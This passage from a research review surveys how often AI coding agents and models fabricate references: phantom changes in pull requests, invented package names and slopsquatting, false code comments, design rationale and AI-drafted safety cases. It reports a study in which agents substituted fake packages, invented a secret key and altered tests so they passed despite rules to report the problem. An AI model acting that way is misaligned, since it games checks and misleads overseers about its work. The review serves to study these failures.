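Only one pair of figures comes close to comparing AI and human writers. About a quarter of the context files first entered their repository in a commit with a visible trace of an agent, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. In those files 4.9% of paths were missing, against 5.5% in the others. These rates include false alarms, and the researchers did not estimate how many of the missing paths in each group were real errors, so the difference may mean nothing. Still, the figures show no sign that agents write many more bad paths than people do.

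The context files did much worse on rules about how the parts of a program may depend on each other. One such rule, "Do not import encoding/json in business code", forbids one part of a program from using a particular library. The researchers turned 184 of these rules into automated checks and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) when they were written. The encoding/json rule had 107 violations, all of which remained at the end of the study.

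A script that only looks up names would miss these violations, since the folders and libraries in the rules usually exist. Agents don't seem to have been the main cause. In 26 of the 33 cases, every violation was older than the project's first context file, and 24 of the rules came from commits without an agent trace. Some teams were describing the code they wanted. One, for instance, was phasing out a library and told agents not to use it while much of the old code still did. A colleague might know about the plan, but an agent has only the rule and the code and may follow either.

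The pattern of describing planned things as real is more extreme in a small group of AI projects. *The Testability Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 projects that combine a language model with modules named after parts of the mind. In 25 of them (42%), the documentation pointed to at least one Python file that was not in the repository. Of the 186 missing files, 159 (85.5%) had never existed in any commit. A single project accounted for 66 of these.

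Chen and colleagues think the developers described planned modules in the present tense. They note that a file might also have existed on a developer's computer without ever reaching GitHub. They did not measure how much of the documentation AI had written, so the 85.5% doesn't measure how often language models fabricate references. It does show that, at least in projects like these, outdated documentation is a poor default explanation for a missing file.

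### Pull requests that describe absent changes

When an agent submits a pull request, the reviewer usually reads the description before the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. These came from *AIDev* (2026), a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub. Each description received a score between 0 and 1:

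s = 0.3 × s_s + 0.4 × s_f + 0.3 × s_t

The term s_s measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The term s_f measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. The term s_t measures whether the description's wording suits the type of task, such as fixing a bug. A score below 0.61 counts as high inconsistency.

Suppose an agent working on the braking controller describes a pull request as "Shorten release delay and add wet-road test" but changes no test file. With s_f at 0 and the other two terms at 1, the score is 0.6, just low enough to count. If the description were instead much too short for a large change, with s_s at 0 and the other terms at 1, the score would be 0.7 and the pull request would pass. Adding "See TR-219" would affect the score only through its length, because the formula doesn't look up references.

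By this measure 406 of the pull requests, or 1.7%, had high inconsistency. The rate varied about twentyfold between agents:

| Agent | Pull requests | High inconsistency | Accepted, if high | Accepted, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
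| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Claude Code had only two such pull requests, so its 50.0% acceptance rate means one was accepted. The study didn't compare the agents' pull requests with human-written ones, so it can't show whether 1.7% is better or worse than people would do. All five agents have also changed since the study.

The researchers read 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all, and sorted them by what was wrong. In 45.4%, the description listed changes that the agent had not made, which they call "phantom changes". A further 22.0% left out important changes, and 18.8% were incomplete or contained only placeholder text. Phantom changes resemble fabricated references because a reviewer who looks for a change, such as a new test, will find nothing. But some may be unfinished work, since an agent that writes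 its description first and then stops would leave the same mismatch. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check whether the pull request contains any changes and to look for markers such as "[WIP]", meaning work in progress.

In the study, maintainers accepted 28.3% of the inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 inconsistent ones, and maintainers accepted only eight of those. Excluding Copilot, the acceptance rates calculated from the table are roughly 62% and 82%, which reduces the gap from 52 percentage points to 20. The association persists when the researchers control for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But this doesn't show that the descriptions led maintainers to reject the pull requests, since an agent that describes its work badly may also have done the work badly.

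The inconsistent pull requests that were merged took longer, with a mean of 55.8 hours compared with 16.0 for the others. This finding is based on 115 cases, and the pattern varied by agent. For Codex the means were 38.6 and 5.7 hours, while Copilot's few inconsistent pull requests merged faster than its others.

The 1.7% is itself probably too low. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand to test the score. About 74% of those it flagged really were misaligned (its precision), but it caught only 55% of the misaligned ones (its recall). A simple correction would be

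406 × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 550 pull requests, or 2.4%

Even this is only a rough guide. The researchers drew the 600 pull requests from separate bands of scores, so the sample does not have the same mix of scores as the full set. If most pull requests scored well and the sample included relatively few of those high scorers, each misaligned description that the scoring missed in the sample could represent many in the full set.

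*Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) uses much the same data, covering 29,669 pull requests by agents, but instead records whether each code change came with a documentation change. It counts a code change without one as a sign of documentation drift. This is a reasonable way to look for when references go stale, but many code changes require no new documentation, and an agent can also update a document incorrectly.

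### Issues and commits that never existed

The closest equivalent of TR-219 in a repository would be a commit message reading "fixes issue 4312" when the project's numbered list of bugs and requests has no issue 4312. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often agents cite nonexistent issues, commits or design decisions in real projects. Language models do write false commit messages in controlled tests, but such tests can't show how many false messages reach a project's permanent history.

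*Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) comes closest. It examines the references that connect a set of 33,596 pull requests by agents to other work, and finds 88 that link one piece of agent-written work to another, by the same agent or a different one. But it takes these references from the timeline that GitHub keeps for each pull request. GitHub adds a reference to the timeline only when its target exists, so the study would miss any reference to a made-up number.

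Researchers could do the missing study with public data. *AIDev* includes linked issues and full timelines for the more popular repositories. A researcher could extract every issue number and commit identifier from the pull request descriptions and look each one up. Failed lookups would need further checking, because maintainers sometimes delete issues or move them to another repository, and an agent may have meant an issue in a different project. The same search on human-written pull requests would provide a baseline.

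A little evidence comes from agents that review other people's code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) sorts developers' replies to such reviews. In 63 discussions, the agent was factually wrong or reported a problem that didn't exist. The researchers concluded in only four that the agent had based its suggestion on something nonexistent or fabricated in the code. The two groups are hard to separate, and neither includes comments that developers didn't reply to.

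### Uncertain authors and missing projects

None of these studies can establish with much confidence who wrote a given sentence. The usual evidence for AI authorship is a trace in the commit, which developers can easily leave out. Many coding agents have a command, usually /init, that inspects a repository and writes the first version of its context file. If a developer then commits the file under their own name, it may look human-written. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) lists not reviewing such files afterwards as a common mistake, which 5 of the 14 practitioner articles studied warn against.

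The labels can also be wrong in the other direction, since a developer may write a file by hand and let an agent commit it. Mixing the groups tends to make them look more alike, so the similar rates of 4.9% and 5.5% could hide a real difference between agents and people. New human baselines are getting harder to collect. Ghimire and Damian cite an estimate that 22% to 29% of active GitHub projects showed traces of agent use by early 2026, and the estimate excludes developers who paste in text from a chatbot.

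The other large gap is that all of these repositories are public, and none of the studies singles out safety-critical software. A company that makes braking controllers may review its documents more strictly than a volunteer project does, but its references often point to records outside the repository, such as a test laboratory's archive or a supplier's files, which neither DOCER nor a search for file paths could check. The rates above are mostly for names of files and functions, which an agent can look up in the repository before citing them. There are no comparable measurements for references to test reports, hazard logs or design records in private engineering projects.

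## What controlled tests of AI-written comments, code and design records find

In a controlled test, researchers know that the model wrote the references. They give it a known input, such as a single function, and ask for a comment or a commit message. They keep everything it produces, whereas a repository contains only the text that developers decided to keep. If the researchers have a complete list of what exists, they can check every name in the output and count the invented ones. They can also repeat a request to see whether the same invented name appears again, or change one condition, such as the model, while keeping the rest the same.

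These tests measure first drafts, because the researchers count errors before anyone reviews the comments or runs the code, as would happen in a real project. Most of the tests also gave the model only a fragment of a project and no way to search the rest, although current coding agents can search a whole project. The error rate also depends on the requests, since obscure questions produce more fabrications than common ones. None of the researchers asked people to write under the same conditions, so any comparison with human error rates is indirect.

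### False comments and missing methods

Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, took 180 methods (functions that belong to a class) from Java projects and asked three models to write a comment for each, without showing them the original comment. One of the researchers then compared the 540 generated comments with the originals, the code and any other methods that the code called. A comment counted as inaccurate if it contained even one false statement. At least half of the comments from StarCoder, an open model, were inaccurate, as were about a third of those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a fifth of those from GPT-4. All three models are now several generations old.

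Most of the errors did not involve references. When Kang and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5's mistakes, the two most common types were false descriptions of the method itself and of other code it used. In one comment, GPT-3.5 wrote that a method would stop with an error if a certain value was not positive, but the method returned a special "not a number" result. Less often, it misstated what the developer intended.

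The other rare type of error was a reference to something missing. The model wrote that a method named getOptions returned everything added with addOption(Option), but the relevant classes had no addOption(Option) method. Since two other types were more common, references like this can account for at most a third of the errors, or about one comment in nine. Kang and colleagues consider them hard to detect automatically, but the model wrote this one as a formal link, which Java's own documentation tool can look up.

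A newer test produced a much more favourable figure for the same version of GPT-3.5. Guelman, Leal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments*, used 142 classes and 273 methods from three popular Java projects. All came from files newer than the models' training data, so no model could have memorised the original comments. Two of the researchers rated each new comment against the original:

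- 58.8% were equivalent to the original, and nearly half of these were better.
- 21.4% needed minor changes.
- 17.1% needed major changes.
- 2.7%, or about 11 comments, were entirely incorrect.

The tests' definitions can explain the gap between a third and 2.7%, but the model used cannot. A long comment with one false clause would fail the 2024 test but might be rated as needing only minor changes in the 2026 test. Comments in the middle two groups could also be accurate but incomplete. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote comments for the same code, but the researchers assessed these only with automatic measures of similar wording, which they found could not replace human judgement.

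Guelman and colleagues had no category for references to missing things, and they excluded original comments with web links. Before the test, they also replaced the 6% of original, human-written comments that either rater thought inaccurate. That figure doesn't mean people did worse than the model, because the raters looked for any inaccuracy in the originals but reserved the lowest score for comments that were wrong throughout.

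### Reviews and commit messages

A model writing a code comment can see all the code it describes, but a model writing a commit message or code review may see only the edited lines and a few around them. In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) tested three small models on such changes after fine-tuning each for the task. The models were CCT5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the newest of which dates from 2024. The study left out commercial models because of the cost. Two annotators judged 792 reviews and 804 commit messages.

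The researchers summarise the result as hallucinations in nearly 50% of reviews and 20% of commit messages. Their definition of a hallucination is broad, as the breakdown shows (the ranges cover the three models):

| Annotators' judgement | Code reviews | Commit messages |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the code change | 23.9–26.5% | 13.1–19.8% |
| Does something other than the task | 0.8–17.4% | 0–0.4% |
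| Is illogical in itself | 1.9–14.0% | 0.4–1.9% |
| Copies the input | 0–4.2% | 0–0.7% |
| Other | 0.4–1.5% | 0% |
| Any of these | 42.8–47.0% | 14.2–21.6% |
| Impossible to judge without more of the project | 22.0–43.2% | 5.6–16.4% |

A model-written review that says "This is a temporary fix" counts as a hallucination because it describes the change instead of commenting on it. Fabricated references fall mainly in the first row. In one review, CCT5 recommended replacing orderPathKey with orderPath, although orderPathKey appeared nowhere in the change. The first row also includes misreadings, such as a commit message that described a change as a fix for version 3 of a protocol when it added support for versions below 3.

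Some of the texts in the last row named a function or a default setting that was not visible in the change but might have existed elsewhere in the project. Liu and colleagues did not look these up, so some may be fabricated references and others correct. Of Llama's reviews, 46.2% were hallucinations and another 41.3% were impossible to judge, so the true share of hallucinations could be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

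Reviews probably did worse because the model has to find a problem to write one, whereas for a commit message it only has to describe the change. Neither rate applies to the pull-request descriptions that coding agents write in real projects, since those agents use much larger models and have access to the whole repository.

### Package names

The most exact counts of fabricated references come from package names. A package is a bundle of code that other programmers can download and use. Public registries list nearly all the packages that programmers normally install, PyPI for the language Python and npm for JavaScript, so an existence check takes a single lookup. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, gave 16 models about 19,000 programming requests each in these two languages. They collected package names in three ways:

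1. They searched each answer for installation commands.
2. They gave the code back to the model and asked which packages it needed.
3. They asked the model which packages would help with the original request.

Any name missing from the registry counted as invented. On average, 19.6% of the names were invented, about 5% for commercial models and 21% for open ones. The models produced 205,474 different invented names. The tests ran in 2024 on models that are now old.

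Many of the invented names were predictable. When the researchers repeated a request that had produced an invented name ten times, about 45% of the names came back every time, and about 60% came back at least once. An attacker can therefore ask a model common questions, note the names it invents and register a package containing malicious code under one of them. A developer who follows the model's advice will then install that package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

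Slopsquatting also defeats the existence check, because someone has since created a package under the name the model fabricated, so a lookup will succeed. Spracklen and colleagues warn that an attacker can add convincing documentation, so even a careful developer who reads about the package may be fooled.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the original study's requests with five newer models in April 2026. It produced 199,840 code samples, compared with 576,000 in the original study. In November, Churilov compared creation dates in the live registries to determine whether a package had existed when the model named it.

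| Model | Python names invented | JavaScript names invented | All names invented | Answers with an invented name | Requests refused or without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% |
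| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of package names that were invented, but the lowest share of answers that contained one. It gave no usable code for almost a third of the requests, and those answers couldn't contain an invented package. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, which may have affected both figures.

For commercial models the rate has hardly changed. The 2024 average was 5.2%, and the best model at the time, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. Even the small improvement on the average may be due to differences in counting. The first versions of Churilov's paper used older package lists and gave 4.62% to 6.10%, a range that includes the old average. About a fifth of the names first counted as invented were no longer counted after a recheck. Many of these were correct code, because some Python packages have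 one name in the registry and another in programs (PyYAML appears in code as yaml). Churilov also took names only from code and installation commands, and asked no follow-up questions. The newer models may also have seen the requests in training, because the requests have been public since January 2025.

The large drop for open models, from 21.7% to 4.80%, compares the average of a whole group with one large model, DeepSeek. Small open models still invent names often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of their Python package names were invented. For one Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the figure was almost half. The overall rate would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted modules that come with Python itself as invented, since these exist but are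 not in the registry. Giving the models retrieved package information reduced the rate from 24.7% to 11.5%.

That remedy did not work in Rust, a language for operating systems and similar software. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, on 2,794 tasks. Neither retrieving information nor asking a model to revise its own answer was effective. Rates of invented packages were also similar across models of different sizes and makers, unlike those for Python in 2024. Rust reduces the security risk somewhat, because a package named in the code isn't downloaded unless a developer or tool also lists it in a separate file.

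Invented names are often close to real ones. All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these were one character away from a registered package's name. Four others were real parts of the JavaScript package Ember that developers can't install separately. These errors are more like an engineer writing DR-41 for DR-14 than like TR-219, because each is close to something real. They all count as inventions in the table because a registry lookup can't distinguish them from names that are entirely made up.

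Attackers have so far used few of the names. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 package names the models had invented (1.1%). At least one of the new packages contained malware, but researchers may have registered others to keep attackers from using the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

### Targets the model has rarely or never seen

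Popular packages appear in training data thousands of times, whereas a company's test reports do not appear at all. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, measured how much this matters. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 short programs that stop just before a call to a cloud service from Amazon or Microsoft. The model must complete the call. The researchers also counted how often each function appeared in a large public collection of code. These are the shares of valid calls by GPT-4o, the best model in the test:

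- 93.7% for functions that appeared more than 100 times
- 78.7% for functions that appeared 11 to 100 times
- 38.6% for functions that appeared at most 10 times

A call was valid if it used a suitable function and supplied the right inputs. The remaining 61.4% in the last group therefore includes wrong uses of real functions as well as invented ones. Another part of the study suggests that such misuse was common, because a small model, StarCoder2-3B, improved more when given a function's inputs than when given only its name. It made valid calls 41.8% of the time without help, 52.7% when given the correct function's name, and 86.8% when also given a list of the function's inputs.

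Documentation can also mislead a model. When the researchers' search tool returned the right page only half the time, StarCoder2-3B's valid calls to common functions fell from 84.4% to 67.3%. Retrieving the wrong test report could mislead an agent in a similar way. However, all the models in this test are old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant pages.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student project at Uppsala University, tested agents that prepare a repository so that its tests can run. Matter wrote small projects that needed a package the agent could search for but not obtain, for example because it had no password for the server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a substitute for the package or altered the tests. An agent system called SetupX, running the model Qwen3.5 Plus, got the tests to pass in all 16 runs. When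 its prompt forbade substitutes and told it to report the problem, it still got the tests to pass in 15 of 24 runs.

The same rule had even less effect when it was in the project's contributor guide. Agents broke it in 21 of 24 runs, and many never opened the file. Combining a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem worked. Matter built a simpler system with both, and neither Qwen3.5 Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna fabricated anything in 16 runs.

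In these experiments the reference was genuine and the agent fabricated the target. In one larger project, a test needed a secret key that wasn't in the repository. The agent invented a key, wrote a package that supplied it and changed the test's expected result to match. An existence check would then find the package and the test would pass, so neither would reveal the fabrication. An agent told to clear a "TR-219 not found" error in the braking project could in principle do the same by creating a file called TR-219. Matter tested missing packages and keys, not missing reports, so it is unknown how often an agent would do this.

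### Reasons and earlier decisions in design records

A model writing a design record could invent the reasons for a decision or the earlier decisions it depends on. Studies of invented reasons have produced figures that are less alarming than they look, given how the researchers calculated them.

In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 100 software design problems from GitHub and Stack Overflow, along with the decision made in each case and the reasons human experts gave for it. They showed the problems and decisions to five models, all now old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked for the reasons. With a plain request, 27.8% of the models' reasons matched one of the experts' (precision), and the models found 62.7% of the experts' reasons (recall). Asking for step-by-step analysis lowered precision to 23.7%,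 and a team of five cooperating agents had a precision of 26.7%.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 72% of the models' reasons were fabricated. The experts gave about two reasons per decision, or 198 in all, whereas the average model gave 455. Even if a model had found every one of the experts' reasons, with one matching argument for each, its precision could have been no higher than

198 / 455 ≈ 44%

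Experts answering questions online may leave out sound reasons for a design because they don't need to list every advantage. The researchers therefore judged the unmatched reasons separately. With the plain request, 64.5% of all the models' reasons were correct and helpful although no expert had mentioned them. Another 4.9% were impossible to assess, and 3.2% were misleading. One misleading reason was that running parts of a program as separate processes would use the computer's resources more efficiently, which does not account for the overhead of passing data between them.

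A sound reason may still not be the one the engineers had. Asked why the release delay is 30 milliseconds, a model might answer that a shorter delay would wear out the valve, which could be sound engineering even if nobody on the team had thought of it. But if the model writes this into DR-14 as the team's reason, the record misstates why the team chose the delay, and an engineer who later fits a tougher valve may think it safe to shorten the delay. Zhou and colleagues judged whether each reason was right but not whether anyone had held it, so even their "helpful" group could contain such inventions.

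Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026), in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, studied the links between decisions. They call an earlier decision a premise of a later one if reversing the first would force a review of the second. In a British government publishing system, for example, record 9 is a decision to store every edition of a document in the program's own database. It depends on the decision in record 2 to have such a database, but record 9 never mentions record 2. People had left out this kind of reference in 16 of 58 cases. Checking that cited records exist can't catch the omission, because there is no reference to check, and an engineer who reverses record 2 and follows its links won't reach record 9.

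The researchers took 60 design records from open-source projects, hid the numbers of any earlier records they cited, and gave models a list of up to 40 earlier records to choose the premises from. Two Claude models had prepared the answer key independently, and the main results use only the 61 premises on which they agreed. Three recent open models did best:

| Model | Chosen records that were premises | Premises found |
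|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74% | 87% |
| Gemma4-26B | 78% | 81% |

Between a fifth and a third of their choices were therefore wrong. One of the researchers examined Qwen's 46 different errors. In 32, the model had picked a record that was on the same topic but that the decision didn't depend on. In six it had picked an unrelated record, in four a decision that the new one replaced, and in one a record that was only historical background. The other three picks turned out to be real premises that the answer key had missed. If a design record cited these picks as grounds for the decision, most would be unsupporting references, like the dry-track TR-207.

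Models chose from a closed list of records, so they had little opportunity to fabricate references. In 3,600 requests, they gave 18 answers that weren't on the list, and Sandulu and colleagues ignored them. Each answer was only a letter standing for a record, so these 18 are weak evidence of how often a model would invent a decision when writing freely.

Neither study counts invented past decisions, and no published test appears to do so. Such a test would be simple to run. Researchers could give a model a project's numbered design records, ask it to write the next one, citing the earlier decisions it depends on, and then look up every cited number and title. Repeating the test with half the records withheld would show whether the model flags missing decisions or invents them. The records the team wrote next would provide the human baseline.

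## What trials of AI-written safety cases find

Every branch of a finished safety case has to end in evidence, so for each branch a model drafting the case must cite a real report, leave the branch open or make something up. Researchers have tested models by comparing their drafts with human-written safety cases and by counting the branches that end in a reference, but they don't report checking whether the cited evidence exists. The rate of fabricated references in AI-written safety cases is still unmeasured, though the trials do show how much the usual scores can miss.

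### The early studies

Graydon and Lehman surveyed the research behind the growing interest in AI for certification and presented their results in May 2025. They found 14 works, of which only three were full conference papers. The rest were workshop papers, preprints, theses and a position paper. Seven proposed that models write safety arguments or parts of them. Six proposed that models suggest defeaters, or reasons why an argument might fail, and four proposed translating arguments into a formal language that software can analyse. Some proposed more than one use. Only eight of the 14 described a test of whether the idea worked.

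Four works tested a model's knowledge of the notation. One group asked 13 factual questions, such as how many elements a goal structure has, and six that asked the model to write something, such as a goal with two sub-goals. Graydon and Lehman point out that the answers are in online manuals, so a model could do well by repeating its training data. Knowledge of the notation is also a small part of writing a safety case. A model that can correctly describe a GSN solution can still put a dangling or fabricated reference in one, such as "TR-219".

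Six studies tested whether a model could reproduce something people had already written. In one, the researchers took 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and asked a model for defeaters. Human raters judged that the model had completely identified more than half of the defeaters on the researchers' list. But the examples in these studies came from papers older than the models' training cut-off, so the answers may have been in the training data. They were also small academic examples that lacked much of the material aviation standards require. Even a perfect match shows only that the model reproduced the original authors' work, which may be poor.

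Other researchers compared several models or several ways of prompting them. Their results help someone who has already decided to use a model choose one. But the scores still depend on a human-written example, so even the highest-scoring model or prompting method may produce poor safety cases.

Graydon and Lehman concluded there was no evidence that models' abilities carry over to full safety arguments in any field. Their 14 open questions include the quality of evidence citations and whether a model would notice evidence against a claim. In the braking project, an engineer might see that the track was dry when opening TR-207 to cite it, but might never open the report when approving a citation in a finished draft.

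One reported example shows how convincing a wrong answer can look. Someone searched Google for safety cases for "PES", which presumably meant programmable electronic systems. The AI summary expanded the letters as "Personal Protective Equipment", then gave a reasonable account of claims, evidence and arguments, followed by advice about masks and gloves.

### Why engineers want drafts anyway

Twelve of the 14 works gave human error as a reason for using models, and six gave cost. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) mentions that a safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to 400 documents. Writing and revising the first draft can take months. People who maintain 400 references by hand will also get some of them wrong, so a tool can make mistakes and still be an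 improvement.

In one study, researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, both now old, write safety cases from a pattern, a template based on successful earlier cases with blanks for the new system's details. The models could fill in a pattern but sometimes misunderstood how its parts should relate. The researchers concluded that models still fell short of human experts and that a semi-automatic approach might be more practical.

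Companies that sell engineering tools also expect people to stay involved. *Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development* (Kirilenko, 2025) sets out the position of Parasoft, the software-testing company mentioned earlier. Kirilenko accepts that a single invented citation could invalidate a certification package, and proposes letting conventional tools produce the findings, restricting the model to rewording them, and linking each statement to the raw results. Kirilenko also warns that a tool that saves ten hours of sorting but adds ten hours of oversight may not be worth having. Parasoft has a commercial interest, and Kirilenko gives no error rate for the approach.

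In *From Data to Evidence*, Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear propose a similar design for drafting nuclear reactor safety reports. They warn that models may write text that the applicant's own documents don't support. Their system would retrieve the evidence first and treat the chain of evidence, rather than the model, as the authority.

Some of the effort of writing a safety case is useful, which complicates the cost argument. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes automation's effect on efficiency from its effect on understanding. Under British nuclear regulation, a safety case is partly a way for an operator to show that it understands its plant. An engineer who works out which test supports the wet-road claim also learns how little the team knows about wet roads, and may not learn this if AI writes the draft.

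Bloomfield, working with the computer scientist John Rushby, also tested a model on 285 claims from real safety cases, with identifying details removed. Google's Gemini Pro reduced each claim to a subject, a verb and an object so that software could reason about it, then turned the result back into a phrase. Comparing the phrases with the originals gave these results:

- 101 claims (about 35%) matched directly.
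- 148 (about 52%) had small differences but kept their meaning.
- 36 (about 13%) had lost or changed their meaning.

Most of the errors were lost detail, as when the model shortened "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities". The model also added verbs to phrases that had none, so a heading beginning "Periodic review" became a statement that a review is performed. This matters for references because evidence nodes in GSN are noun phrases. The same change could turn "Cold-weather release test", a heading in a test plan, into a statement that the team had run the test.

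Translating back might not reveal the error, because the second translation would faithfully repeat the mistaken statement. As Bloomfield notes, this check mainly confirms that the two translations are consistent with each other. The 13% is a rate of altered claims in a translation task, so it can't be used as a rate of fabricated evidence.

### The Baidu Apollo trial

A fuller test appears in Odu, Belle and Wang, in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*. Apollo is an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers chose the component that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go, and first wrote a safety case for it by hand:

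1. They listed five functions of the component, such as predicting an obstacle's position, and put "wrongly" before each to get five malfunctions.
2. They considered these malfunctions in seven situations, such as a vehicle at a junction, and derived four safety goals.
3. They turned the goals into requirements and filled in argument templates from three of the six stages of AMLAS, a method for writing safety cases about machine learning.
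4. Two of the researchers rated the draft on nine criteria, discussed their ratings and revised it.

This work produced sixteen artifacts, such as descriptions of the system, its requirements and the results of integration tests. The finished safety case had 38 GSN elements, including 15 goals, 6 strategies and 5 solutions.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to write the same safety case, five times with each of two prompts. The detailed prompt contained the argument pattern, rules for the notation, a worked example from another system and information about Apollo, including artifacts from the manual work. The short prompt asked only for a safety case for Apollo's trajectory prediction component in the form of a tree. They compared the drafts with the human version using three measures of textual similarity, on which 1 means identical:

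| Measure | Detailed prompt, mean | Short prompt, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Semantic similarity, which compares meaning | 0.82 | 0.212 |

The detailed prompt clearly made the drafts more like the human one. Much of the increase may come from copying, though, since the prompt contained material the researchers had used to build the human version. The researchers also wanted to know whether a model could outperform human experts. They can't determine that from this comparison because the human safety case is the standard, so a draft that improved on it would score lower for being different.

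The scores also don't measure whether the model cited evidence that didn't exist, and Odu and colleagues report no check for this. If a draft reproduced 37 of the 38 elements word for word and replaced the last with a fabricated test report, about 97% of the elements would still match. A draft would also score lower for citing a real, relevant report that was missing from the human version. The five drafts from the short prompt would be the most interesting to check, because the model had no project documents to cite.

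The human baseline also has gaps. AMLAS calls for a log of erroneous behaviour, but the researchers assumed that no errors had occurred and left the log out of the argument. They describe the integration test results in one sentence and don't say who ran the tests. One requirement limits the average error in an obstacle's predicted position to one millimetre, but the paper gives no measurement against it. None of the nine review criteria, which include clarity, vagueness and correct use of the symbols, covers whether the evidence exists. The reviewers' combined average was 1.28 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

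The researchers wrote the demonstration from public information, and they acknowledge that Baidu's own experts haven't reviewed it. But if it is used as the correct answer, a model could earn a perfect score by copying it in full, including the reference to the missing error log. A fair count of bad references would have to check both versions for references to documents that don't exist.

### Generated cases as graphs

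Text similarity also ignores the arrows that connect claims to their support. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) tried to measure these arrows separately in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*. They compared AI-written cases from two earlier projects with the human versions. One project supplied 32 generated cases and 2 human ones, and the other, a 2024 study of patterns by Odu and colleagues, supplied 185 and 5.

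A program paired each human-written element with a generated one so that the total similarity was as high as possible. Node recall is the share of human elements that found a partner. The program then looked at the arrows between paired elements. Precision is the share of the generated arrows that also appear in the human case, recall is the share of the human arrows that the generated case reproduces, and F1 combines them:

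F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Source of cases | Node recall | Arrow precision | Arrow recall | Arrow F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier GPT-4 project | 0.990 | 0.197 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| Odu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.753 | 0.489 | 0.529 | 0.503 |

Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the generated cases capture content more reliably than structure. Wrong arrows could matter a great deal in the braking controller's safety case outlined earlier, which has ten elements and nine arrows. Suppose a model kept all ten elements but attached the steering report, TR-198, to the wet-road claim and the stopping-distance report, TR-207, to the steering claim. Node recall would be 100%. Seven of the nine arrows would be correct, for an F1 of 0.78, higher than either result in the table. Both reports would pass an existence check, but neither would support the claim it was attached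 to.

The reported scores are weaker evidence of this problem than they appear. The earlier projects had published only the text of the generated elements, so Ikhwantri and Marijan asked GPT-4o to add the arrows afterwards. A low score could therefore reflect their linking prompt as well as the original drafts. They also had only seven human cases for comparison, and two sound arguments may have different arrows, since one engineer might organise the braking case by hazard and another by component.

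The high node recall is doubtful too. The published definition sets no minimum similarity for a pair, so an element could be matched with one that has little to do with it. In the first set, the generated cases averaged 16.2 elements and the human ones 11.5, so almost every human element could have been matched. In the second, the averages were 17.1 and 24.2, a ratio of 0.71, which is not far from the reported recall of 0.753. Average text similarity was very low, at 0.042 and 0.105 on a scale where 1 means identical. Unless the program used a threshold that the paper doesn't mention, node recall may largely measure how long the generated cases were.

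Neither measure would detect fabricated references. If a model wrote "TR-219, section 4" in place of "TR-207, section 4", the two elements would probably still form a pair and all the arrows would match, giving an F1 of 1.

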